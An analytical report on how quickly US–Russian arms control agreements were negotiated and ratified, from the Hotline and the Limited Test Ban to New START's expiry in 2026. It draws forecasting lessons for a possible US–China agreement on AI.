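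Rose Gottemoeller led the American delegation and Anatoly Antonov the Russian one. They met in Rome on 24 April 2009, and their delegations held the first full session in Moscow on 19 May. Gottemoeller (2010), in *Shaping a Common Vision of Security between Russia and the United States*, wrote that the whole negotiation took a little under a year. Brooks (2021), reviewing her book on the talks in *How to Succeed at Arms Control Despite Tough Odds*, gives 15 months, apparently counting from January 2009, when Secretary of State Hillary Clinton gave Gottemoeller the job. The START I negotiations had taken nine years, under six American chief negotiators.

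### What the negotiators inherited

By 2009 both governments had spent fifteen years applying START I, including the hundreds of pages of detail, mostly on verification, that Brooks and his Soviet counterpart had completed in 1991. They already had shared definitions, routines for exchanging data and notifying each other of changes, and inspectors who had visited the other side's bases. Gottemoeller had worked on START I as a junior State Department representative in 1990 and 1991.

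The new delegations cut much of this. START I had 12 kinds of inspection, while New START has two, with at most 18 inspections a year. According to NTI's *Rose Gottemoeller on her new book, Negotiating the New START Treaty*, part of the pressure to simplify came from the US Navy and Air Force, which wanted inspections to interfere less with their operations.

The negotiators also changed how the treaty counts warheads. START I assigned a fixed number to each type of missile. Under New START, Gottemoeller explains, each side declares how many warheads a missile actually carries, and inspectors check the front end of the missile to confirm it. Each missile and bomber also has its own identifying number so that inspectors can tell them apart. Even with START I to work from, the inspection protocol took longer than the White House had expected, and a senior official there asked Gottemoeller why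 she could not just "get it done".

New START required only modest cuts. It lowered the ceiling on deployed warheads from the Moscow Treaty's 2,200 to 1,550, about 30 percent. But when it took effect, Russia had only 1,537 deployed warheads under the treaty's counting rules, and the United States had 1,800. Russia therefore had none to cut, and the United States had to cut 14 percent. The treaty counts every bomber as one warhead, whatever it carries, which avoided a repeat of the long arguments over bombers in START I.

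The limit on missiles and bombers was harder to agree on, because the United States had many more of them than Russia. In July 2009 the presidents could agree only on a range for the limit, from 500 to 1,100. The delegations settled on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers including those not in use.

### What the presidents settled in advance

In London Obama and Medvedev had approved a written instruction that the talks would cover strategic offensive weapons. They put cooperation on missile defense into a separate document, as Gottemoeller told Interfax (2009) that May. When the Russian delegation later tried to add missile defense to the treaty, she could point to the instruction and refuse. She also thinks the presidents' clear orders discouraged both teams from stalling or raising new subjects.

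The American side had weaknesses too. Brooks writes that the government's ability to negotiate such a treaty had "completely atrophied", and that the White House never gave Gottemoeller the rank of ambassador, which would have shown the Russians that she could speak for her government. But American agencies disagreed with each other much less than usual, and Gottemoeller had far more Russian speakers than Brooks had had. She and Antonov also already knew each other.

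When the Russians seemed to be stonewalling on the numbers that autumn, she asked Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to come to Geneva and meet his Russian counterpart. The two men decided nothing there, but the Russians began to work seriously on the limits. Mullen later helped persuade the Russians in Moscow to accept the identifying numbers. The last military questions in START I had also required a meeting of the two chiefs of staff, in 1991.

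### The missed date

In Stanford FSI's *Negotiating with Russia and the Art of the Nuclear Arms Deal*, Gottemoeller calls the early pressure of the expiry date "absolutely vital" to the treaty's success. But the delegations missed the 5 December deadline, and the presidents signed four months late. The NTI summary is too generous when it describes the delegations as keeping to the agreed timetable.

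START I allowed five-year extensions, but neither government wanted one, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010). Moscow had a particular reason to let the treaty expire, because American monitors would then have to leave its Votkinsk missile plant. The deadline therefore put more pressure on Washington than on Moscow.

On 4 December Obama and Medvedev promised to keep working in the spirit of START I, but this was a political commitment that gave inspectors no right to visit anything. The last American inspector had to leave Russia by midnight that day, as Gottemoeller (2010) recalled in *Let's Get Back to Work with Russia* while the Senate was still considering the new treaty. The Moscow Treaty's ceiling still applied, but without inspections. The two sides exchanged no data on their forces until New START took effect 14 months later, and inspections resumed only in April 2011.

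By December two disputes were holding up the treaty. One was over telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. START I had required each side to share nearly all of it. Russia was testing new long-range missiles and the United States was not, so Russia would have given away much more. The other was the old argument over missile defense. Over the holidays Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, linked the two by saying publicly that if the Americans wanted data on Russian missiles, they should hand over data on their missile defenses.

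Gottemoeller thought Putin was going to end the talks, according to CISAC's *Will the U.S. and Russia Extend 'New START' By February?*. She credits Medvedev with standing up to him. A large American delegation went to Moscow in January, and CISAC says the two sides reached final agreement on the terms by the end of that month.

In February 2010 Romania announced that it would host American interceptors, and Medvedev raised missile defense again. Ploughshares' *Obama intervened often in START negotiations* reports that Obama told him by phone that he would rather walk away from the treaty than accept limits on defenses. They settled the matter much as Shevardnadze and Baker had in 1989. The treaty's preamble acknowledges that offensive and defensive weapons are related, and Russia stated separately that it might withdraw if American defenses grew enough to threaten its forces. Each side also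 agreed to share telemetry from up to five launches a year.

To save time, Gottemoeller had suggested that the presidents sign the treaty and the main verification rules, and that the delegations finish the technical annexes afterwards. The White House turned this down. Brooks was surprised that she proposed it, since conservatives during the Cold War would have been furious to see verification left for later.

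### Extension, suspension and expiry

The Senate approved New START in December 2010 after a hard fight, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. It was to last ten years. Dumbacher notes in *Nukes Without Limits* that it allowed only one five-year extension.

Donald Trump's first administration held out for a broader deal that would include China. Sokov thinks that US–Russian working groups came close to an agreement in 2020, but they did not reach one. Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, 16 days before the treaty was due to expire. He and Putin agreed on the full extension by phone on 26 January, and it took effect on 3 February. They had no text to negotiate, and Biden did not need another Senate vote. A forecaster should treat this as a renewal and leave it out of a base rate for new agreements.

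The treaty was in poor condition by then. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. New working groups, which Sokov considers promising, met in December 2021 and January 2022. The United States refused to continue them after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. When the United States changed its mind in 2023, Russia refused. Putin had suspended Russia's participation in the treaty that February, while promising to stay within the treaty's limits.

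In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the limits informally for a year after the treaty expired. Trump first called this a good idea, but in January 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump on New START* (2026), he told The New York Times, "If it expires, it expires." New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally answered Putin's offer and that Trump called for a new, "modernized" treaty instead. For the first time since 1972, the two countries had no binding limit on their strategic weapons and were not negotiating one.

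### Since February 2026

Officials from both countries had discussed a six-month informal understanding in Abu Dhabi that week. They agreed that new arms control talks needed to start quickly, according to Africanews' *US, Russia seek new arms talks as last nuclear pact expires* (2026). Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said on 11 February that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. Asked on 17 February whether there was an informal deal, the State Department's Christopher Yeaw said, "I know of no such agreement" (Liang, Kimball and Flatoff, in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*).

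In April Yeaw said that the United States had given Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reports that diplomats could not confirm that any had been delivered in writing. Russia, too, has used linkage. In June its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Moscow saw American signals but that a full dialogue would require, among other things, a change in American policy toward Russia, according to *Рябков* (2026) in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета.

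The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in September that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take a long time (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no timetable and did not announce arms control talks (The Korea Times 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to say that formal talks would begin, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Коммерсантъ 2026, *Рябков*).

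Ten months after officials agreed to launch talks quickly, the delegations have not held a first session. Such delays are now fairly normal. Sokov estimates that Washington and Moscow were negotiating for all but about five years between 1969 and 1991, but for only about five years between 1992 and 2025. Forecasters who expect talks to follow soon after an announcement are relying on a Cold War pattern that largely no longer holds.

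### Deadline or inherited text

The limits on strategic offensive weapons have reached an expiry date four times, and the two sides reached an agreement in time only once, when they extended an existing treaty. The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, 20 months before the presidents signed SALT II. START I expired four months before the presidents signed New START. Biden and Putin extended New START in 2021, two days before it was due to expire, and Trump and Putin let it lapse in 2026.

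In 2009 the two governments probably negotiated when they did because START I was about to expire, and they finished quickly mostly because they could build on its text. The best comparison is START I itself, for which Bush and Gorbachev missed their June 1990 deadline by 13 months. The rules for counting and inspection were still unfinished when that deadline passed. Gottemoeller and Antonov started with those rules largely written and missed their own deadline by four months. They might have taken two or three years without the expiry date, and if they had not had START I to work from, they would probably have had little more than a statement of principles by the end of 2009.

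A deadline and established terms do not help if a president does not want the treaty. In 2026 the two governments again had a fixed date, as well as a text and inspection rules they had used for years, but they did not open talks.

A US–China negotiation on AI would begin without an earlier agreement to provide a deadline or a text to work from. Washington and Beijing have no binding agreement on AI, so neither would lose inspections or limits if the talks dragged on. A summit can serve as a deadline, but leaders can hold one without finishing the deal, as Bush and Gorbachev did in June 1990. The two governments would also have to agree from scratch on questions such as what counts as a large AI model and what an inspector may see inside a private company's data center. The United States and the Soviet Union took 22 years, from the first SALT session to the signing of START I, to develop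 the rules that New START reused. AI negotiators might borrow some of the methods, but New START's pace is a better guide to a second AI agreement than to the first. An expiry date in the first agreement would give negotiators a deadline for the second.

The United States and Russia held the first New START session on 19 May 2009 and signed the treaty nearly 11 months later, on 8 April 2010. It entered into force about 10 months after that, on 5 February 2011. The talks moved quickly mainly because negotiators could build on START I's text and inspection system, START I was due to expire, the cuts were modest, and both presidents wanted a treaty and had limited its subject in advance. Disputes over missile defense and telemetry helped delay the signing until four months after START I expired.

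## Narrow agreements that were concluded quickly, 1963–2002

Washington and Moscow have concluded several agreements faster than New START, usually with no earlier text to work from. Most covered communication, accidents or conduct at sea and did not limit weapons. An AI incident channel between the United States and China would belong in the same group.

### After the Cuban missile crisis

The United States proposed a direct link between the two countries' leaders in April 1962, and the Soviet Union did so in July, both at a disarmament conference in Geneva. Each proposal was part of a plan for complete disarmament that had no chance of acceptance. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, urgent messages between John Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. On 12 December the United States gave the conference a paper that listed the link among measures the two sides could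 adopt separately, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*. The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding six months later, on 20 June 1963. It entered into force that day as an executive agreement, and the Hotline, a telegraph line with a radio circuit as a backup, was working by 30 August. Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step forward".

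The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed within weeks. Its final talks lasted only ten days, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had begun negotiating a test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958. Those talks ran almost continuously until January 1962 and failed mainly over inspection, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. In 1958 a conference of experts had recommended 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land, ten more on ships, and visits to the site of any tremor that might have been an underground explosion. The Soviet Union would allow no more than three such visits a year on its territory, while the United States eventually lowered its demand to seven.

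Detecting an explosion in the atmosphere did not require inspectors, so in September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed to ban only atmospheric tests. Kimball and Boese note in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that Moscow, which had just resumed testing, insisted on a comprehensive ban. It rejected another limited proposal in 1962.

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev changed his mind and called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections when the American envoy, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague met him in Moscow on 15 July, and they agreed to leave out underground tests. The delegations initialed the text on 25 July and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it entered into force on 10 October. France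 and China refused to join, but the treaty could take effect without them.

The same three governments had failed for years to agree on a ban with inspections, then agreed in ten days on one without them. This is the clearest evidence in the record that verification slows negotiations. But verification cannot be the whole explanation, because Moscow had already turned down the limited ban twice. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and Harriman guessed, in a telegram summarized by the Office of the Historian, that Khrushchev also wanted as many countries as possible to sign in order to isolate China, his rival for leadership of the communist world.

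Sokov instead concludes that delegations should keep meeting even when deadlocked, so they can move quickly when the politics change. The State Department also credits the earlier talks with narrowing the disagreements. Counting from the first session in 1958, the treaty took 4.8 years to sign. The ten-day figure is useful to forecasters only if they already know that the parties have dropped the part they could not agree on.

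### Agreements alongside SALT

In the early SALT sessions, the two delegations found that both governments worried about accidental nuclear war, and they set up two working groups to address it. The groups had drafted two agreements by the summer of 1971. The governments signed both on 30 September, and both took effect that day, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. Under the first, each side promised to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. Each side also promised advance notice of missile launches that would leave its own territory in the other's direction. The second agreement added satellite circuits to the Hotline.

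The Soviets had wanted more, including joint action against an attack by a third country and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft, according to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026). The final agreement covered only precautions and notifications. The start of the negotiations is hard to date exactly. Counting from the first SALT session gives 22 months, which is an upper limit because the working groups formed later.

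The Incidents at Sea agreement addressed dangerous encounters between US and Soviet ships and aircraft. As the Soviet navy expanded in the 1960s, its ships and aircraft met American ones more often, and both sides bumped, buzzed and pretended to attack each other. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber making low passes near the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. The United States had proposed talks that March, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the Soviet Union accepted only in November 1970.

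The first round of talks on incidents at sea took place in Moscow in October 1971, the week the two governments announced Nixon's visit, and the second in Washington the following May. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* puts each round at nine days and attributes the speed to naval staffs discussing practical matters away from politics. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft. They dropped this demand on the understanding that the two sides could return to it later, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. The navy chiefs signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, during the Moscow summit, and it took effect immediately. Among other things, it bans simulated attacks and shining searchlights at another ship's bridge. The two navies meet every year to discuss complaints.

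The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War took longer, although it required much less of anyone. Nixon and Brezhnev exchanged ideas about it at the end of the same summit and signed it in Washington on 22 June 1973, almost thirteen months later. In *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War*, the two governments promised to avoid situations that could lead to nuclear war and to consult urgently if such a danger arose. Brezhnev had originally wanted the two powers to renounce using nuclear weapons against each other. Kissinger spent much of the year weakening the wording, because NATO relied on the American threat to use nuclear weapons if the Soviets invaded Western Europe. The final text leaves obligations to allies unchanged. Even an agreement that needs no verification can take a long time to negotiate if its wording matters to other governments.

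### Notifications in the 1980s

In August 1983 the United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on adding fax machines to the Hotline. The Soviets had broken off both sets of missile talks by December, but the Hotline delegations met again in January, April and July 1984. They signed an agreement on 17 July, eleven months after the talks began. The subject was small enough for the Soviets to keep it separate from the dispute over missiles.

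The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers began as a more ambitious idea. In 1983 a group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centers in each capital that would watch around the clock for dangerous events, stay in contact during a nuclear terrorism incident and host discussions of nuclear doctrine. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in November 1985 to have experts study the idea, and the experts met informally in May and August 1986. Formal negotiations took three days, on 13 January and 3 and 4 May 1987, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. The leaders still had to approve the result (Reagan Library 1987), and Shultz and Shevardnadze signed it on 15 September.

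By then the centers mainly sent and received the notifications that other agreements required. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration for shrinking the plan. But it also cites CIA reports from the talks saying that the Soviet delegation insisted on confining the centers to nuclear matters.

Reagan proposed in November 1982 that each side announce its missile tests in advance. Moscow would not consider such measures apart from a full treaty on strategic weapons, so the proposal stayed inside the START talks. In mid-May 1988, with a summit in Moscow approaching and START far from finished, the two governments agreed to separate it. They signed a launch notification agreement of six short articles on 31 May. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice before launching an ICBM or a submarine-launched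 missile, and must state the launch area and the expected impact area. The two governments separated another measure from START in September 1989, when they agreed to announce major exercises involving bombers.

### The cuts of 1991 and the Moscow Treaty

Weapons cuts have also come quickly on two occasions. On 27 September 1991, five weeks after the failed coup against Gorbachev, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles. He also promised to remove shorter-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Bush's officials feared that the Soviet government might lose control of similar weapons scattered across its republics. Bush asked Gorbachev to do the same, and Gorbachev announced matching measures eight days later, on 5 October. No delegations met, and Bush did not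 need a Senate vote.

In November 2001 George W. Bush told Putin that the United States would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years. Bush saw little need for a treaty, but Putin wanted a binding one. They signed the Moscow Treaty at a summit about six months later, on 24 May 2002. It has five short articles. The negotiators could leave out counting rules and inspections partly because START I and its inspections were still in force, and partly because neither side was asking for a concession. The United States had already chosen its number, and Russia, which was struggling to pay for its forces, had earlier suggested a lower one. The treaty needed Senate approval and entered into force on 1 June 2003.

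### What the quick agreements had in common

| Agreement | Start of the count | Signed or announced | Time taken | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | US paper, 12 December 1962 | 20 June 1963 | 6 months | Executive agreement |
| Limited Test Ban (three parties) | Final talks, 15 July 1963 | 5 August 1963 | 3 weeks; 4.8 years from the 1958 talks | Treaty |
| Nuclear accidents and improved Hotline | First SALT session, 17 November 1969 | 30 September 1971 | 22 months at most | Two executive agreements |
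| Incidents at Sea | First round, October 1971 | 25 May 1972 | 7 to 8 months | Executive agreement |
| Prevention of Nuclear War | Moscow summit, May 1972 | 22 June 1973 | 13 months | Executive agreement |
| Hotline fax link | First round, August 1983 | 17 July 1984 | 11 months | Executive agreement |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | First formal session, 13 January 1987 | 15 September 1987 | 8 months | Executive agreement |
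| Launch notification | Separation from START, mid-May 1988 | 31 May 1988 | 2 weeks; 5.5 years from the US proposal | Executive agreement |
| Cuts in short-range weapons | Bush's speech, 27 September 1991 | 5 October 1991 | 8 days | Political commitments |
| Moscow Treaty | US announcement, November 2001 | 24 May 2002 | 6 months | Treaty |

The starting points differ, so these durations should not go into one average.

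None of these agreements gave either side new rights to inspect the other's territory. Only the last two reduced weapons, and in both cases each government decided largely for itself what to give up. Only the Limited Test Ban and the Moscow Treaty went to the Senate. START I, which required both inspections and negotiated cuts, took nine years to sign. A treaty can also be signed quickly but take effect much later. The Threshold Test Ban, signed in 1974, took effect only in 1990, as did the other treaty on underground explosions.

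Talks on narrow subjects could still be slow to start. The Soviet Union took more than two and a half years to accept talks on incidents at sea, and the proposal on launch notices was pending for more than five years. Both negotiations were short once the two governments agreed to handle the subject separately. A forecaster should therefore find out whether both sides accept a separate agreement, because one of them may want the small deal only as part of a larger one.

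Crises explain some of the timing. The Hotline and the test ban came within ten months of the Cuban crisis, and Bush acted soon after the Soviet coup. Each time, both governments had reason to fear the same thing. The invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan set SALT back, because they made one side angry at the other. Proposals for a direct link and a limited test ban also existed before the Cuban crisis, so the governments did not have to invent them. These are only three cases, drawn from a list of successes. Other frightening moments, such as the nuclear alert during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, were not followed by a comparable agreement within months.

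Summits are easier to use in a forecast because governments usually announce them in advance. Negotiators finished the Incidents at Sea agreement, the Prevention of Nuclear War agreement, the launch notification agreement and the Moscow Treaty while their leaders were preparing for a summit. Small agreements are useful at a summit when the large one is not ready, as happened with START in May 1988.

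Signing an agreement quickly did not always lead to a working system. The Hotline opened ten weeks after signature and the Risk Reduction Centers six and a half months after, but the satellite circuits promised in 1971 began operating only in January 1978. In June 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a joint center in Moscow where their officers would share early warning data. Alberque and colleagues list the center among the failures, along with a broader launch notification agreement signed that December, and blame a lack of trust and disputes over missile defense. Both plans required much more than the 1988 agreement, which is still in use.

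### Whether they were quick because they constrained little

Governments may have reached these agreements quickly because they were giving up nothing they wanted. If so, the agreements offer little encouragement. The Limited Test Ban is good evidence for this explanation. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that it did nothing to slow testing or the growth of the arsenals, and notes that 54 percent of American tests between 1945 and 1980 took place after 1963. Kennedy had won the Joint Chiefs' support by promising an aggressive program of underground tests. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public, but Kimball and Boese say this also weakened the pressure for a complete ban.

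The Prevention of Nuclear War agreement has a worse record. Four months after signing it, the United States put its forces on a higher nuclear alert during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war without telling Moscow beforehand. Kissinger, who had negotiated the agreement, later wrote that it had achieved little.

The Incidents at Sea agreement has a much better record. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that the number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Relations were improving at the time, so the agreement may not explain the whole drop, but Pedrozo opposes a similar agreement with China and has no obvious reason to exaggerate this one's success. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident.

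The agreement also kept working when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeated violations around the USS Harlan County and considered postponing the annual review. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a legal adviser argued that the review was the place to complain about violations, and the delegation went to Moscow in May. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised it at reviews, and that the Americans had changed how their own planes approached Soviet bombers. The agreement therefore changed what both navies did, but it did not settle how close ships and aircraft could come to each other, and Russian aircraft flew very close to American ships in 2016 and 2017.

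The Hotline constrains nobody, so it can be judged fairly only by whether leaders used it when they needed it. The United States used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to explain its fleet movements in the Mediterranean, and leaders used it again in 1973. The Risk Reduction Centers have also been used in a crisis. American forces went on high alert on 11 September 2001. With the Pentagon's military link to Moscow down, the State Department used its center to tell the Russians that the alert was not aimed at them.

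Gottemoeller and Zhukov compare this with January 1995, when Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket and Yeltsin's forces went on alert. Norway had notified the Russian Foreign Ministry, but the message never reached the military. They think the Russian center would probably have passed the message on. They admit that nobody can show how many crises such channels have prevented.

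The objection therefore holds for most of the weapons but not for behavior. It also doesn't account for 1991, when the two presidents gave up thousands of warheads in eight days. They could move that fast because neither waited for a way to check on the other.

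## What happens after signature: the Senate and other delays

After leaders sign a treaty, their governments still have to approve it, which took six months for the INF Treaty and more than three years for START I.

### From signature to entry into force

The president ratifies treaties after the Senate consents, as the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) explains, though people often say that the Senate ratifies them. A treaty with another country goes through six steps.

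1. Transmittal: the secretary of state gives the president the signed text with a detailed analysis, and the president sends both to the Senate. There is no deadline.
2. Committee: the Foreign Relations Committee holds hearings, writes a report and drafts a resolution of ratification. It usually acts within a year or two, but it can also do nothing.
3. Conditions: senators debate the resolution and can add conditions by simple majority.
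4. Vote: two thirds of the senators present must approve the resolution.
5. The other side's ratification: the other government follows its own procedure, before, during or after the Senate's.
6. Exchange of instruments: the president signs a document ratifying the treaty, and the two governments exchange these documents. The treaty usually enters into force at that point.

Some conditions cause more trouble than others. An amendment changes the treaty's text and a reservation changes what the United States must do, so the other government must agree to either. An understanding only clarifies a provision, and a declaration gives the Senate's opinion. A senator who doesn't want to vote against a popular treaty can vote for an amendment that the other side is sure to refuse. The Senate usually defeats such proposals and settles for understandings, but since the mid-1980s it has attached significant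 conditions to every major arms control treaty. When it approved the INF Treaty, it insisted that later presidents keep to the interpretation it shared with the president at the time. Senators were reacting to the Reagan administration's claim that the ABM Treaty allowed tests of missile defense components in space.

The end of a two-year Congress can also delay a treaty, because all proceedings on it lapse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). If the committee has approved the treaty but the full Senate has not finished with it, the committee has to start again. The treaty itself never lapses, so SALT II stayed with the committee until October 2000, when the Senate returned it to the president, almost 15 years after its limits would have expired.

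### The votes

The vote counts below come from *The Ratification Premium* (2018), a study by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz of how presidents win approval for arms control treaties.

| Treaty | Senate vote | Months from signature to Senate vote | Months from signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | 80–19 | 2 | 2 |
| ABM | 88–2 | 2 | 4 |
| Threshold Test Ban | 98–0 | 195 | 197 |
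| SALT II | No vote | – | Never |
| INF | 93–5 | 6 | 6 |
| START I | 93–6 | 14 | 40 |
| START II | 87–4 | 37 | Never |
| Moscow Treaty | 95–0 | 9 | 12 |
| New START | 71–26 | 8 | 10 |

Every treaty in the table that reached a vote passed, and only New START's vote was close. It got 71 of 97 votes, six more than the 65 it needed. These large majorities make Senate approval look easier to get than it is, because presidents and Senate leaders avoid votes they expect to lose. The Senate has formally defeated one arms control treaty, the multilateral Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, by a vote of 48–51 in 1999. More often, a treaty without enough support stays in committee.

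### The Threshold Test Ban: sixteen years

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Ford sent it to the Senate in 1976, along with a companion treaty on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. The Senate did not approve either treaty for another 14 years.

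The main American objection was verification. An outside observer had to estimate the size of an underground explosion from distant earthquake sensors, and the estimate depended on the local rock. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States wanted additional verification before it would ratify, and the two governments opened talks on it in November 1987. In the Joint Verification Experiments, each side let the other's scientists measure one of its tests. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments with making ratification possible. In June 1990 the two governments agreed on new protocols, which let each side measure the other's larger tests by how the shock wave spread through nearby rock. The Senate then approved the treaty unanimously, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990.

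The long wait mattered less than it might seem, because in 1976 each government had announced that it would observe the 150-kiloton limit until ratification. As with SALT II, the forecast date for the limit taking effect depended on whether an informal promise counted. Leaving verification for later saved time only before signature. Nixon and Brezhnev reached a quick agreement in 1974, but their successors still had to negotiate the verification that ratification required.

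### START II: approved twice, never in force

George H. W. Bush and Yeltsin signed START II on 3 January 1993, 17 days before Bush left office. Both governments first waited until START I took effect in December 1994. According to *Arms Control After START II* (Woolf and Goldman, 2001), the Senate then delayed the treaty for most of 1995, partly because of a dispute between the Clinton administration and some senators over reorganizing the State Department. The Senate approved the treaty on 26 January 1996.

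Yeltsin had sent START II to the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, in 1995. Many deputies thought Russia had conceded too much, since the treaty banned land-based missiles with several warheads, the core of Russia's force. They were also fighting Yeltsin on other issues. As Washington pressed harder for approval, the treaty seemed more useful to them as leverage over NATO's expansion and American policy in Iraq and Yugoslavia. The Duma postponed scheduled votes after American airstrikes on Iraq in December 1998 and on Yugoslavia in March 1999 (Bleek, 2000, *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved*).

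The Clinton administration tried to help in 1997 by agreeing to a protocol that gave Russia five more years to make the cuts. The two governments also signed agreements that made four former Soviet republics parties to the ABM Treaty and defined which shorter-range missile defenses it allowed. Meanwhile Congress tried pressure, and from fiscal year 1998 it barred the administration from spending money to cut American forces below START I levels until START II took effect.

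In December 1999, parties allied with Putin won control of the Duma and Yeltsin resigned. Putin won the presidential election in March 2000, and the Duma approved START II on 14 April by 288 to 131. By then age and lack of money were shrinking Russia's nuclear force anyway, so the treaty would have required the United States to give up more than Russia. But the Russian law approving the treaty barred the government from exchanging instruments of ratification until the United States had approved all the 1997 agreements.

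The Senate had approved START II before the protocol existed, so the two legislatures had approved different versions of the treaty. The Senate would probably have accepted the new deadline if that were all it had to approve. But Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, believed that the ABM Treaty was no longer in force, and Clinton never submitted the other agreements because he expected the Senate to reject them. Clinton had also sought Russian consent to a limited missile defense. Cirincione and Wolfsthal (2000) judged that Russia would reject any deal the Senate would accept.

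George W. Bush took no action on the 1997 agreements either. He withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, nine and a half years after the signing. When the Senate approved START II 87–4 in 1996, a forecaster would reasonably have thought that the hard part was over.

### What New START cost

Obama needed at least nine Republican votes for New START. Edelman's paper for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments lists Foreign Relations Committee hearings on nine days between April and July 2010. The Armed Services Committee held five more, according to a record cited in Trachtenberg's *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026).

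The administration concentrated on persuading Jon Kyl, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, whom his colleagues trusted on nuclear weapons. Kreps and colleagues report at least 30 exchanges between Kyl and administration officials. When Obama submitted the treaty in May, he promised $80 billion to modernize the nuclear weapons program. After Republicans gained seats in the November elections, he added $4.1 billion, for a total of about $85 billion over ten years. Kyl turned against the treaty anyway, and the administration won over another conservative, Bob Corker. On 18 December Obama also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit American missile defenses. The Senate voted four days later. If it had not voted before the new Congress met in January, the treaty would have gone back to committee and then to a more Republican Senate.

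Only part of the $85 billion was a cost of the treaty, because Obama agreed that the arsenal needed some modernization and would have paid for some of it anyway. But he said the promise went beyond what he would have chosen.

### Why hawkish presidents pay less

Most senators cannot judge whether another government will keep a treaty, so they look at who signed it. In a formal model by Kreps and colleagues, a dovish president, who would like to cut weapons whatever the other side does, might sign even with a likely cheater, so senators learn little from the signature. A hawkish president would sign only if the other side seemed likely to comply, so the signature itself reassures them.

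A dovish president can solve the problem by getting an endorsement from a well-informed senator known to be tough. The senator can ask for something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. The endorsement is informative even if everyone knows about this deal, because the senator would demand much more to endorse a treaty with a country likely to cheat. The paper calls the extra cost of winning the endorsement the ratification premium.

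To win support for SALT I, Nixon promised the Joint Chiefs a new submarine and bomber, programs that Kissinger said the administration was "determined to do anyway". Carter raised his planned increase in defense spending to about 4 percent while seeking votes for SALT II. George W. Bush promised almost nothing to get the Moscow Treaty approved, while Obama had to promise much more for New START.

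With four cases, this is suggestive evidence at best, and the pairs do not match closely. New START had a new inspection system for senators to question, while the Moscow Treaty had none of its own, and Russia invaded Georgia between the two treaties. A simpler explanation is that Democrats vote for arms control whoever is president. In the paper's figures, at least 83 percent of voting Democrats supported each treaty that reached a vote, while Republican support ranged from 7 to 100 percent. A Republican president can therefore usually count on both parties. The paper acknowledges that hawkish views are not easily separated from plain partisanship. Under either explanation, a forecaster should give a treaty better odds in the Senate if a Republican president signed it.

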